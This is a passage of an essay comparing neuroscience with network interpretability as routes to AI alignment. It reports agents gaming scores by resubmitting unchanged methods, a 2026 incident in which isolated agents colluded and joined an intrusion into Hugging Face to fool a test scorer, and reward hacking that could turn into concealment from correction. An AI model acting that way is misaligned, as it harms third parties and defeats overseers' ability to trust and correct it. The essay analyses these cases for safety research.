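If "a few years" before the pandemic means three, the mouse project took about six years to reach a preprint and eight to reach a journal. A similar project that started now would reach those stages in about 2032 and 2034. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a much stricter standard, which requires AI to outperform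 top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both dates are conditional on AI meeting that standard before 2100.

If advanced AI arrives on the earliest of these dates, the mouse project would finish too late. Network researchers could still fit in about five rounds of work, each lasting four months, the time between Betley's finding and the OpenAI paper. The latest date would leave time for about three mouse projects in a row, so someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s has much less reason to reject brain research for being slow.

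### Automated alignment researchers

Network experiments may become even cheaper, because AI systems can run some of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

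For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel. Each of the five chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results on a forum and kept going for up to 48 hours. On each test, the program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the new method had closed:

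closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these improvements over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one test.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs at most $960, which is less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. This excludes chip time and the human work of building the tests.

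The human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would typically be about five points too high.

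The agents looked for training methods that work and didn't explain how the networks produced the misbehaviour. But interpretability uses a similar cycle of changing a model, running it and measuring the result, so much of it could be automated in the same way. Software can also help neuroscientists analyse their recordings, but it can't shorten a mouse's pregnancy or the weeks of waiting after surgery. If seven weeks of a ten-week experiment are spent waiting for the animals, instant analysis would save three weeks at most.

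### Animals, patients and networks

The figures so far leave out the harm that experiments do. To study loneliness, Liu and colleagues had to isolate mice. They also operated on them, restrained some in tubes for an hour and killed many for their tissue. Harvard's animal-care committee approved the work. Experiments on people face tighter limits, since putting electrodes inside the brain carries surgical risks. Researchers usually have to work with patients who need an operation anyway, and must get each patient's consent and a review board's approval. These rules protect people, but they add time and restrict what researchers can test.

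Olah writes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that animal research can be worth the suffering it causes, but he is glad he doesn't have to make that judgement for each experiment. He also wants people to think critically about whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. If they did, the low cost of running copies could make the problem worse, because one team could harm thousands of them. Studies of emergent misalignment might then need ethical review too. For now, the harm to animals is far more certain than any harm to networks, so the ethical case favours studying networks. A small chance of harm could still matter if researchers run enough experiments.

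### Cheap errors

Cheap experiments also produce cheap errors. If an experiment can give a convincing but false result, someone has to check it, and checking costs money. Let *q* be the chance of such a result and *k* the cost of a check that reliably exposes it. Then

cost per correct finding = (*c* + (*p* + *q*)*k*) / *p*

Using the earlier invented prices, suppose network experiments give four false results for every correct one, so that *q* = 0.08, and each check costs $10,000. A correct finding then costs ($1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000) / 0.02 = $100,000, twice as much as before. Suppose brain experiments give only one false result for every correct one, but each check costs as much as the original experiment. A correct finding then costs ($500,000 + 0.2 × $500,000) / 0.1 = $6 million. That is still 60 times the cost of a correct finding from networks, even though a larger share of the positive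 results from networks are false.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how easily a single experiment can mislead. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found a strong effect in a model with 32 billion weights but almost none in two smaller ones. The effect also faded when fine-tuning could make more complex changes to the weights. Other groups had found emergent misalignment in smaller models with different training data, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this experiment alone that small models are safe from it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts experiments in which it appeared in three model families, even when fine-tuning could change every weight.

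Further cheap experiments helped show where the effect is strongest. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics with four kinds of task, such as giving advice or summarising, and fine-tuned a separate model on bad examples of each combination. The misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on another topic than to another kind of task on the same topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe it as broad but uneven. A neuroscientist could also test whether a result held only in one strain of mice, but it would take months.

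This defence fails when no reliable check exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks have results that are hard to judge, and that automated researchers could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other agents would notice. Developers might then be confident that a system is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that public tests can measure, but still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. An agent looking for evidence that a model is safe could do the same, and if no hidden test exposed it, lower costs would only give developers false reassurance sooner.

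### The next dollar in a crowded field

Premise 4 is about the next finding, which may cost more than past ones because crowding lowers *p*. Research on emergent misalignment already shows signs of this. Vetter and colleagues found four Llama features that could induce the effect, and three of them overlapped with features that another group had reported. The overlap is good evidence that the features are real, but another study confirming them would add little.

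Automation could speed up the crowding. In the Anthropic experiments, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking shared another. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents proposed more unusual ones. In a broader test of behaviour, the winning novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Automated researchers can therefore be made to try less common methods, but the results may not be better.

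With the invented figures, crowding would have to cut *p* from one in 50 to one in 5,000 before a network finding cost $5 million at $1,000 per experiment. The evidence here doesn't suggest a drop that large across the whole field, though it could happen on a narrow topic that hundreds of people already study. Companies also pay for much of the network research, so a donor's money may go to experiments that would have happened anyway. Few people study brains specifically to help alignment, so a donor there is more likely to pay for something new. A funder who accepts premise 4 therefore still has to look for neglected questions about networks, such as failures that no public test measures yet.

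## Humans as the only existence proof of robust values

Premise 5 is that findings about networks are worth enough to alignment for their low cost to count. The main challenge to it starts from people. Robust values are values that keep guiding conduct when knowledge, circumstances or power change, and alignment researchers would like AI systems to have them. If some people already do, those people are an existence proof, an actual case which shows that something is possible. As an argument for neuroscience, the challenge has four steps:

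- (a) Some humans have robust values.
- (b) Nothing else does.
- (c) Some mechanism in the human brain and its development produces them.
- (d) Studying brains is the way to find that mechanism.

If all four steps are true, years of cheap experiments on networks might never uncover what alignment needs most, and a finding about the brain could easily justify its cost. Doubt about any step weakens the case for recording neurons. Steps (a) and (b) are also in tension, because a standard strict enough to exclude every AI system may exclude people too.

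### Questions with guaranteed answers

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field was neglecting the evidence that humans provide. Turner wrote the piece and credits Pope with the habit behind it of asking how humans handle whatever part of alignment seems hard. A year earlier, Turner had thought people were too dumb and messy to learn from.

Turner's example is an old exercise in alignment theory, which is to design an AI that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible. Diamonds are easy to define, so the exercise seemed to isolate the problem of making a system care about something in the world and not just about its own sensor readings. Theorists approached it through mathematical models of ideal agents, but Turner objects that they had little evidence that this approach was productive. Some people do care about diamonds, and some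 sequence of causes made them care. The question of what those causes were therefore has an answer, while the question of how to give an ideal agent the same concern may have no useful one.

Turner then imagines an alien visitor who mentions that its species has trained computers made of protein, some of which ended up with human values. He thinks many alignment researchers should make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it, even before they knew whether the method worked at higher levels of intelligence or was easy to understand. The protein computers represent people, and the aliens represent evolution. Unlike evolution, the aliens meant to produce this result, but Turner doesn't think that affects the point.

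One critic replied that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry. People want a scarce symbol of wealth, largely because of marketing, so existing minds don't solve the exercise as the theorists set it. Turner came to regard the precise definition of a diamond as a distraction, but the objection still exposes a limit. The guaranteed answer explains how a person came to have her particular values. Turner wants to be able to build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the process to build one that presses green buttons instead. Explaining how a person got her values might not give him that control.

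Another critic compared the argument to saying that nuclear forces hold an untapped wealth of energy, which is true but unhelpful until someone finds a way to extract it. A defender answered that people have worked hard on nuclear energy, whereas alignment researchers have hardly tried to learn from humans. This neglect is a fair reason to expect some easy discoveries, but it doesn't show how valuable they would be.

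An answer is also guaranteed to exist in networks. When Claude declined to blackmail the executive in the test described earlier, something in its weights and activations caused it to decline, and researchers found part of the cause. So the existence of an answer isn't enough to favour studying brains. The answer in a brain has to be worth more than the one in a network, and steps (a) and (b) are meant to show that it is.

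Cameron Berg, another advocate of learning from humans, notes that many AI safety proposals leave certain decisions to a person. In "safety via debate", for example, two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which one won. Berg points out that such schemes assume something about the judge's mind makes her safe to trust. He thinks it is the processes by which people care about others and reason about right and wrong, since few people would want a psychopath as the judge. He proposes to work out these processes as algorithms and build refined versions into AI systems, which he expects to learn at least partly from rewards. If that succeeded, the systems might no longer need a human judge.

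A sceptic objected that a trustworthy adult has spent 30 to 50 years negotiating with other people, caring for them and facing their judgement, and that this experience is hard to reproduce or reduce to something simpler. Berg replied that young children, and even chimpanzees, help others who are struggling with a task. He thinks experience tunes something that was there from the start. He may be right, but a child who helps a stranger is still far from able to competently judge arguments between machines.

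### Human values, goodness and safety with power

Step (a) sounds obvious partly because the phrase "human values" covers so much. In the weakest sense, every human has human values by definition, including torturers. A stronger claim is that a person is good, meaning that she treats others well in the circumstances she usually meets, and this is true of plenty of people. A still stronger claim is that she would stay safe with great power, meaning that she would go on treating others well when nobody could stop her from doing otherwise. Hardly anyone has been in that position, and few of the historical examples are reassuring.

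In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, asked how people would feel about a human as an arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe. His own answer was "Not great." An AI system far more capable than its makers might be in that position. Carlsmith thinks the role is dangerous whoever fills it, so the danger may have little to do with how human a mind is. He would prefer developers to build systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system might refuse an abhorrent order, as a conscientious objector does, without resisting retraining or shutdown.

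Humans are a poor model for this kind of safety, since they object strongly to both. Good values don't guarantee it either. Carlsmith notes that, on the usual picture, an AI with perfect values and supreme power would still not let anyone switch it off. A researcher who found out what makes a person kind might therefore have learned how to build a benevolent ruler, which many people would hesitate to do.

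Mineault and colleagues raise the problem themselves in the "Are Humans Safe?" passage of their roadmap. They doubt that copying an exemplary person would solve it. Even copying Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values, and the copy might behave differently in new surroundings, much as identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying selected properties instead, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds.

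This could work well for perception, because engineers can test whether a vision system resists misleading images without also testing its values. Values may be harder to separate from each other. Berg suspects that many prosocial processes also have antisocial effects. For example, a system that truly loves its neighbour may also hate whoever kills that neighbour. Selective copying also weakens the existence proof, because humans show that cooperation can exist alongside favouritism and war. If no human has the capacity for cooperation without some capacity for the other two, a system that copied only the cooperation would be as untested as any other design.

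Berg has a better reply to the charge that human morality is too flawed to copy. People make that charge using human moral reasoning, so human moral reasoning can find fault with itself. He thinks this ability may be the most important process to understand. It would be valuable in an AI system if the system also acted on the faults it found, which people often don't.

### What power does to people

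Nobody can make a volunteer a dictator to see what happens, but psychologists have studied smaller amounts of power. *Out of Control!?*, an article on self-control and prosocial behaviour, reviews two views of the evidence. On the older view, power corrupts: people who feel powerful follow selfish impulses more, empathise less and care less about prevailing norms. On the newer view, power amplifies whatever dispositions a person already has. In simplified form,

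corruption: conduct = *d* − *kP*

amplification: conduct = (1 + *P*)*d*

Here *d* is how considerately someone behaves without power (negative for selfish people), *P* is the amount of power, and *k* is how strongly power corrupts. If *k* = 1 and *P* = 3, both formulas give −4 for a selfish person with *d* = −1. For a considerate person with *d* = 2, the corruption formula gives −1 and the amplification formula gives 8. Selfish people in power therefore provide little evidence about which view is right, so considerate people are the more useful cases to study.

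*Power can increase but also decrease cheating* (2024) describes an experiment that comes close to this test. The researchers led some participants to think favourably about cheating and others unfavourably, and made some feel powerful and others powerless. Participants who felt powerful relied more on these thoughts. As amplification predicts, power increased cheating when the thoughts were favourable and reduced it when they were unfavourable.

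A much larger body of evidence fits this view, though less directly. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, led by the school's Tyler Sabey. Power turned people towards rewards and affected their emotions more than their thinking. What someone does with that extra drive presumably depends on what she finds rewarding. But the theory behind the research holds that people with little power attend more to threats, so a powerful person might do harm through carelessness without any change in her values.

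Power and bad conduct may be linked partly because of who obtains power. Across five studies with 1,366 people, *Cheating at the Top* (2022) found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did. Lacking power can also make people dishonest. According to *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, people with less power lie more to promote themselves because they feel less esteemed in their organisations. The effect of power on corruption also seems to vary with culture.

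This is mildly good news for step (a), since it suggests that power need not make a good person worse. It establishes little about extreme power, because a volunteer who feels powerful during an experiment still has to live with the consequences of what she does there. Amplification isn't very reassuring at the extreme anyway. With *d* = −0.1, a flaw too slight for anyone to notice, and *P* = 100, conduct falls to −10.1. Most people probably have a few flaws of that size.

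### Animals and psychopaths

The largest difference in power that most people experience is between themselves and animals. People who would never hurt a neighbour pay others to confine and kill animals for food. The animals can't retaliate, complain or vote, and critics of the existence proof take people's treatment of them as a sign that human kindness depends on rough equality of power.

Defenders answer that some people do care about animals, including vegans who give up meat on moral grounds and get nothing from the animals in return. An existence proof needs only some cases, and the task is to align an artificial system rather than reform a whole civilisation. These vegans are probably the best evidence for step (a), because their concern for others persists across a huge gap in power. But a vegan still lives among equals who can praise or punish her, and giving up meat is a small sacrifice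 compared with giving up supreme power.

Psychopaths have human brains and general intelligence, and grow up in human societies, yet they care little about the suffering of others. So these things together don't guarantee good values. This partly helps Berg's project, because comparing people who have ordinary concern for others with people who lack it might show which processes matter. But the comparison is a poor version of ablation, because a researcher can ablate one part of a network and leave the rest unchanged, while two people differ in thousands of ways.

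One participant in the discussion of Berg's proposal imagined a psychopath who knows what he lacks and is extremely careful not to deceive himself in his own favour. Nobody in the discussion could say whether such people exist. If they do, good conduct has more than one source, so copying the usual instincts may not be the only way to produce it.

### Equality and institutions

People also behave well because others can make them. Baldi and Segerie, in an article comparing the safety of natural and artificial intelligence, start with the wars, genocides and extinctions that human intelligence has caused. They credit humanity's survival to several layers of protection: first innate empathy, then parents, moral rules, the watchfulness of other people, laws, and finally police and prisons. They add that these layers together have never fully solved the problem.

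*AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, makes a similar point about delegation. Norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to hand a task to a person, but they still don't constrain AI agents. If that is right, part of what makes human values look robust lies outside the brain, and a complete account of one person's neurons would miss it.

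Even small acts of generosity can depend on an audience. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people 20 minutes of either a film chosen to arouse a desire for power or a documentary about China. Each person then divided some money between herself and a girl in need, either in front of the experimenter or by sealed envelope. The film's effect on generosity depended on whether the experimenter was watching. This was one modest experiment, and it studied wanting power rather than having it.

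Pope thinks the enormous variation in how people treat others, especially the weak, is useful. If similar brains and upbringings can produce both cruelty and lasting concern for strangers, the differences between those people might show what to adjust, and an engineer could aim for the best human cases or beyond them. He also argues that nobody can tell which mechanisms depend on equality until they have a detailed account of how human values form, just as nobody could learn the limits of aircraft from the loads that birds can carry.

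The variation should help researchers understand how people behave with ordinary amounts of power, but there are almost no cases to compare outside that range. Pope's demand for a detailed account also counts against his own side. A critic asked him for a single example from human psychology of an explanation as mechanistic as he wanted. Without one, neither defenders nor objectors can claim to know whether the mechanism would survive unlimited power.

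Another participant suggested testing this by training artificial agents with very unequal amounts of computing power, seeing whether they keep cooperating, and adjusting their built-in drives until they do. The proposal is sensible, and it would mean experimenting on artificial neural networks.

### Language models as a second case

Step (b) was easier to believe before language models. Evolution selected creatures for reproductive success, though they had no concept of it. But a language model learns what people mean by "honest" and "cruel" from large amounts of human writing before its developers start to shape its conduct. Carlsmith argues that these concepts are at least available to guide that conduct. He points out that models can play characters who follow human ideas of good and bad, and that developers haven't found it very hard to produce reasonably decent assistants.

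He thinks people who became more worried after the Sydney episode should become a little less worried each time a new assistant behaves well. He also asks why, if models have alien aims, none has yet been caught reasoning that it wants a different world from humans and should therefore take over. He compares models to image classifiers, which handle most new photographs well, even though someone trying to trick one can make it mistake a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. A model's values might likewise be strange in places and still good enough in the cases that matter.

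The models are strange, as he admits. In one transcript of a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, the model kept using phrases like "they parted illusions". A model can also know what people value without being guided by it, especially under pressure.

In July 2026, many models came under that kind of pressure at once. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company examining the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion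 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

The agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task and unethical, but they took part because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. When the attack took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

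The incident is very direct evidence about robust values, because the agents had the relevant concepts and applied them correctly but didn't act on them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks for the benefit of the "swarm", and one that reasoned, "We should obey collective". Such loyalty to one's own group at the expense of outsiders is also a familiar human failing, which Mineault and colleagues want to avoid copying. The incident is strong evidence that these models' values weren't robust, but much weaker evidence that they weren't human-like.

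Mother Jones mentions many similar but smaller incidents, in which models responded to innocuous instructions with actions nobody had intended. But these are failures of particular systems. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI may also have trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain their loyalty. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They relied on one of the models involved to read most of the records and couldn't rule out that it misled them. Carlsmith's question about takeover also remains open, since these agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test.

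A defender of (b) can say that humans have robust values and networks don't only if both are held to the same standard. If "robust" means usually decent in ordinary circumstances, many people meet the standard, and so do many language models for much of the time. If it means safe with unlimited power, no human or current network has shown that it qualifies. The defender needs a standard in between, such as refusing to join in an obvious wrong when everyone around is doing it. Some people have passed that test even when it meant great personal loss. One agent passed it in July, though nobody knows whether it would do so again. A researcher with access to the model could find out by running copies of it under varied conditions.

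Language models acquired much of whatever decency they have from humans, so they aren't an independent second case. But they acquired it from text, without anything resembling a childhood or a human brain. If training can make those values more reliable, a developer won't need to know how brains produce them.

### From evolution to mechanism

Step (c) is about how a brain produces good values, which is easy to confuse with why evolution favoured them. Parents who cared for their children probably left more descendants, which may explain why care is common, but it doesn't explain what happens in a girl's brain as she comes to care about her brother. An engineer who knew how that mechanism worked could try to build it directly. This is a reply to critics who argue that AI systems won't have empathy because they won't undergo the same evolution.

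Turner argues that genes probably don't specify human values directly. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and her brain probably doesn't store it in a predictable place, just as researchers find it hard to locate the concept "tree" inside a trained network. It is hard to see, then, how genes could specify circuitry that detects thoughts of death and attaches fear to them. The same goes for concepts such as fairness or the welfare of strangers. Presumably, genes determine simpler things, such as which sensations feel good and how experience changes the connections between neurons, and values then form through learning.

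This is an inference that no experiment has confirmed. The brain's specialised regions do sit in similar places in different people, so genes can rely on some coarse landmarks. If the argument is right, though, it makes humans more relevant to AI, because human values would come from a learning process shaped by fairly simple rewards. It also shifts attention from the finished brain to the way the brain learned.

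Step (c) is certainly true in a weak sense, because whenever someone acts kindly, her brain produces the act. To be useful, the mechanism must also be compact enough for researchers to understand and for engineers to rebuild in a system that isn't a person. Berg's project and Steven Byrnes's programme to reverse-engineer human social instincts both depend on the mechanism being that compact.

Sceptics suspect that human values depend on a delicate balance of many short-term rewards, tuned over a very long time. They point to contraception, which lets people satisfy a desire while preventing the reproduction that explains why the desire evolved. On this view, an engineer who copied only a few of the rewards would upset the balance. Turner thinks the evidence for such complexity is surprisingly weak given what deep learning has achieved. The mismatch with evolution doesn't trouble him, because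 nobody is going to build AI by rerunning evolution. He cares about whether a learning process reliably produces certain values within one lifetime. This disagreement is hard to settle by argument because nobody has yet described the mechanism in enough detail to show how many parts it has.

Baldi and Segerie estimate that producing an aligned brain takes about two decades, compared with about a year for a leading AI model. Developers typically train a general model first and align it afterwards, but a child growing up among other people learns about the world and about right and wrong at the same time. Baldi and Segerie suggest trying a similar mixture in AI. The idea comes from ordinary knowledge of how children develop, and researchers could test it by training networks both ways.

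### Studying people without recording neurons

Step (d) has the largest gap. If some humans have robust values, that is a reason to study humans by whatever method works. Psychologists can follow children as their concern for others develops and compare different upbringings. Historians can study people who had power over others and held back. A participant in the discussion of Turner's argument mentioned the Geneva Conventions, because declassified British and American archives document how officials reached their decisions about them.

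Even Berg's algorithms need not start from neurons. A psychologist might ask a volunteer to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which usually wins money for a stranger. A standard model assumes that she updates her estimate *V* of a symbol's value after each result:

*V*(new) = *V*(old) + *α*(*r* − *V*(old))

Here *r* is the reward and *α* is her learning rate. Suppose her estimate starts at 0 and the reward is 1. Her estimate rises to 0.3 if *α* = 0.3, but only to 0.1 if *α* = 0.1. If she learns faster when playing for herself than for the stranger, the gap between the two rates measures something about how she processes another person's gains. The psychologist can estimate both rates from her choices alone. One study found a correlation of 0.44 between people's learning rates for prosocial actions and how much they reported imagining themselves in other people's positions. The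 sample was very small, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The roadmap's case for neuroscience includes work like this, because Mineault and colleagues define neuroscience to cover purely behavioural research on cognition. They also expect selective copying to be most straightforward at the level of what the brain computes and which procedure it uses, where researchers can often make progress without knowing what any single neuron does. A reader could therefore accept much of their argument about humans without wanting to fund neural recordings.

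Voudouris and colleagues show that alignment could use a lot of other research on humans. People help curate the training data, supply the preferences that models learn from, audit finished models and oversee them at work, yet researchers have studied these judgements very little. The paper identifies five weaknesses: people's judgement is biased and depends on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't check work beyond their expertise. Its remedies come mainly from the cognitive and social sciences. The aim also differs from Berg's, since better supervision would help even if nobody learned what makes the supervisors good.

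*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers training a model of human values on people's answers to many questions. Because people have limited knowledge and various biases, the wording of a question can change the quality of their answers. Researchers can compare wordings in experiments with volunteers, which cost far less than brain surgery.

A defender of (d) can reply that behaviour doesn't reliably reveal motives, which is what makes alignment hard. Someone who is kind because she cares and someone who is kind because she fears punishment may act alike until nobody can punish them. Before then, only the mechanism inside them could reveal the difference. This is a good argument, and the same argument leads alignment researchers to study the internals of networks instead of relying on tests.

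Studying robust values in human brains runs into the limits on recording from living people described earlier. Neuroscientists can record in much finer detail from mice, as in the study of loneliness, but nobody offers mice as an existence proof of robust values.

So the value of brain research to alignment, *v*_B, should include only what recordings add to what cheaper studies of people would have found. Suppose that understanding human alignment is worth 1,000 times as much as other findings, as the defender quoted earlier claimed. Recordings would then have to supply more than a tenth of that value to exceed the break-even factor of 100. Nobody has estimated the share, but recordings of human brains are still so coarse that they may not supply that much.

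## Whether findings carry over to the AI systems that matter

A finding helps alignment only if it is true of the AI systems that could do serious harm, and developers haven't built most of those systems yet. The value *v* in the first section's inequality therefore depends on a chance. Let *t* be the chance that a finding carries over to the systems that matter, and *u* what it is worth if it does. Then

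*v* = *t* × *u*

For research on today's networks, *t* depends on how much later AI resembles them, while for research on brains it depends on whether the things that make people behave well would also work in a machine.

### From one network to the next

When auditors study a released model directly, their findings need to carry over only when the company trains a successor. Training usually starts from new random weights, so the new model won't store a concept in the same units as the old one, and a map of the old model helps little in interpreting it. But the auditors can rerun their code on the new model for little more than the cost of computing and see directly whether the earlier result still holds.

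Several findings have held up in more than one model, including the units that oppose a signal, the "toxic persona" feature and some of Anthropic's workspace results. Others varied by model. One misalignment persona had almost no effect in smaller models, and which training methods made planted quirks easiest to read sometimes depended on the base model.

All of these are language models of broadly similar design. The results are decent evidence that findings hold across developers and model sizes, but they can't show whether findings would still hold if developers switched to a very different kind of AI.

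### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, expects such a change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He thinks they are mistaken and expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would learn and think by principles similar to the brain's.

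Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. People have used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody has written a program that does what the cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He thinks language models lack it. For example, he says they can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help.

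He also expects the new kind of AI to arrive suddenly. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level ability. Once a prototype looked at all impressive, 30 person-years of work or less might turn it into a superintelligence. In that case, alignment researchers would have very little time to rerun their experiments on it, and the main advantage of easy retesting would disappear.

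Good behaviour in language models might not carry over either, for a reason Byrnes gives in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* (January 2026). He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation. Training pushes them to produce what a person would have written, and people usually interpret instructions sensibly. In reinforcement learning, however, a system tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. A system rewarded for removing memory leaks from a program might delete all the code, since that also removes the leaks. Today developers respond to such behaviour by switching the system off, adjusting the reward and training again. Byrnes expects that to work until a system plans well enough to anticipate the correction and conceal what it is doing.

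Byrnes says his forecast could be wrong, and others dispute it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers could combine a brain-like algorithm with large amounts of imitation, which would make the change more gradual. Another commenter quoted Beren Millidge, a former neuroscientist, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the systems that Byrnes fears may have more in common with present networks than he thinks.

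*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes a position close to Byrnes's, accepting that language models contain no hidden schemer but treating this as a sign that they can't become generally intelligent, not that general intelligence will be safe. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that position harder to hold. The agents involved were built on language models and took part mainly to learn how to fool a scorer, which is the kind of loophole-seeking Byrnes expects from reinforcement learning. He had already written in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models were becoming less applicable. But in July 2026 he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. If developers come to rely more on reinforcement learning, the networks that researchers study will be closer to what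 he worries about.

How confident in Byrnes's forecast would a funder have to be before moving money from networks to brains? Let *b* be the probability that the dangerous systems will be brain-like. As an extreme case, suppose that findings about networks are worthless if they are, that findings about brains are worthless if they aren't, and that a finding which does carry over has the same value in both fields. Networks are then the better investment if

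(1 − *b*) / *c*_N > *b* / *c*_B, or equivalently *b* / (1 − *b*) < *c*_B / *c*_N

The invented prices in the section on costs give a cost ratio of 60, so *b* would have to exceed 60/61, or about 98%, for studying brains to be the better choice. Byrnes may be that confident, but few other people are.

One weakness of the calculation is that Byrnes builds theories from published neuroscience rather than running brain experiments. A year of his time may cost no more than a year of an interpretability researcher's, and if findings cost the same in both fields, the threshold falls to 50%. So his forecast gives a funder a fairly good reason to support theoretical work like his, but a much weaker reason to pay for new brain recordings.

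Even brain-like AGI would be a program running on chips. Its developers could save, copy and alter it, so the first two premises would be true of it. Byrnes supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it for such a system. Some of what the system learned might be hard to put into words, like the many unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. If each concept takes careful study to understand, researchers won't be able to get through millions of them. The system would also keep learning as it ran, so an explanation could go out of date, and a company that kept pausing its system for inspection might lose to a less careful competitor. Network researchers now depend on a language model's weights staying fixed while people use it. They would lose some of that convenience with a system that kept learning, though they could still take a snapshot and experiment on copies of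 it.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

The case for studying brains depends on findings carrying over to AI, and Byrnes has worked out in detail how they might. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem produces useless output at first and becomes useful through experience, much as a network does in training. He assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to it, including the cortex and striatum (together about 80%) and the cerebellum (about 10%). The figure is about 96% in the summary of his earlier talk for the Foresight Institute. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and genes largely determine what it does.

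A mouse, for instance, runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird of prey. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains why evolution could not have built this reaction using the mouse's visual cortex. The cortex has to learn what things look like, so genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to expanding dark shapes. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder visual detector, connected directly to a circuit for running away. Turner's argument about the fear of death, in the last section, has the same structure.

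The steering subsystem also rewards the learning subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may run similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward gaining social status. Byrnes thinks all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from such rewards. A learning algorithm with no reward wouldn't develop that desire. If programmers set the reward of the game-playing program MuZero to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever.

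Neuroscientists disagree about whether so much of the brain starts out knowing nothing. Byrnes cites work on newborns which suggests that the cortex doesn't control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also argues that most parts of the cortex have a similar structure, as you would expect if they all ran one general learning algorithm. But many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, believe that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret, because even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds and may already have learned a lot. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher who proposed a related theory in 2016 calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis".

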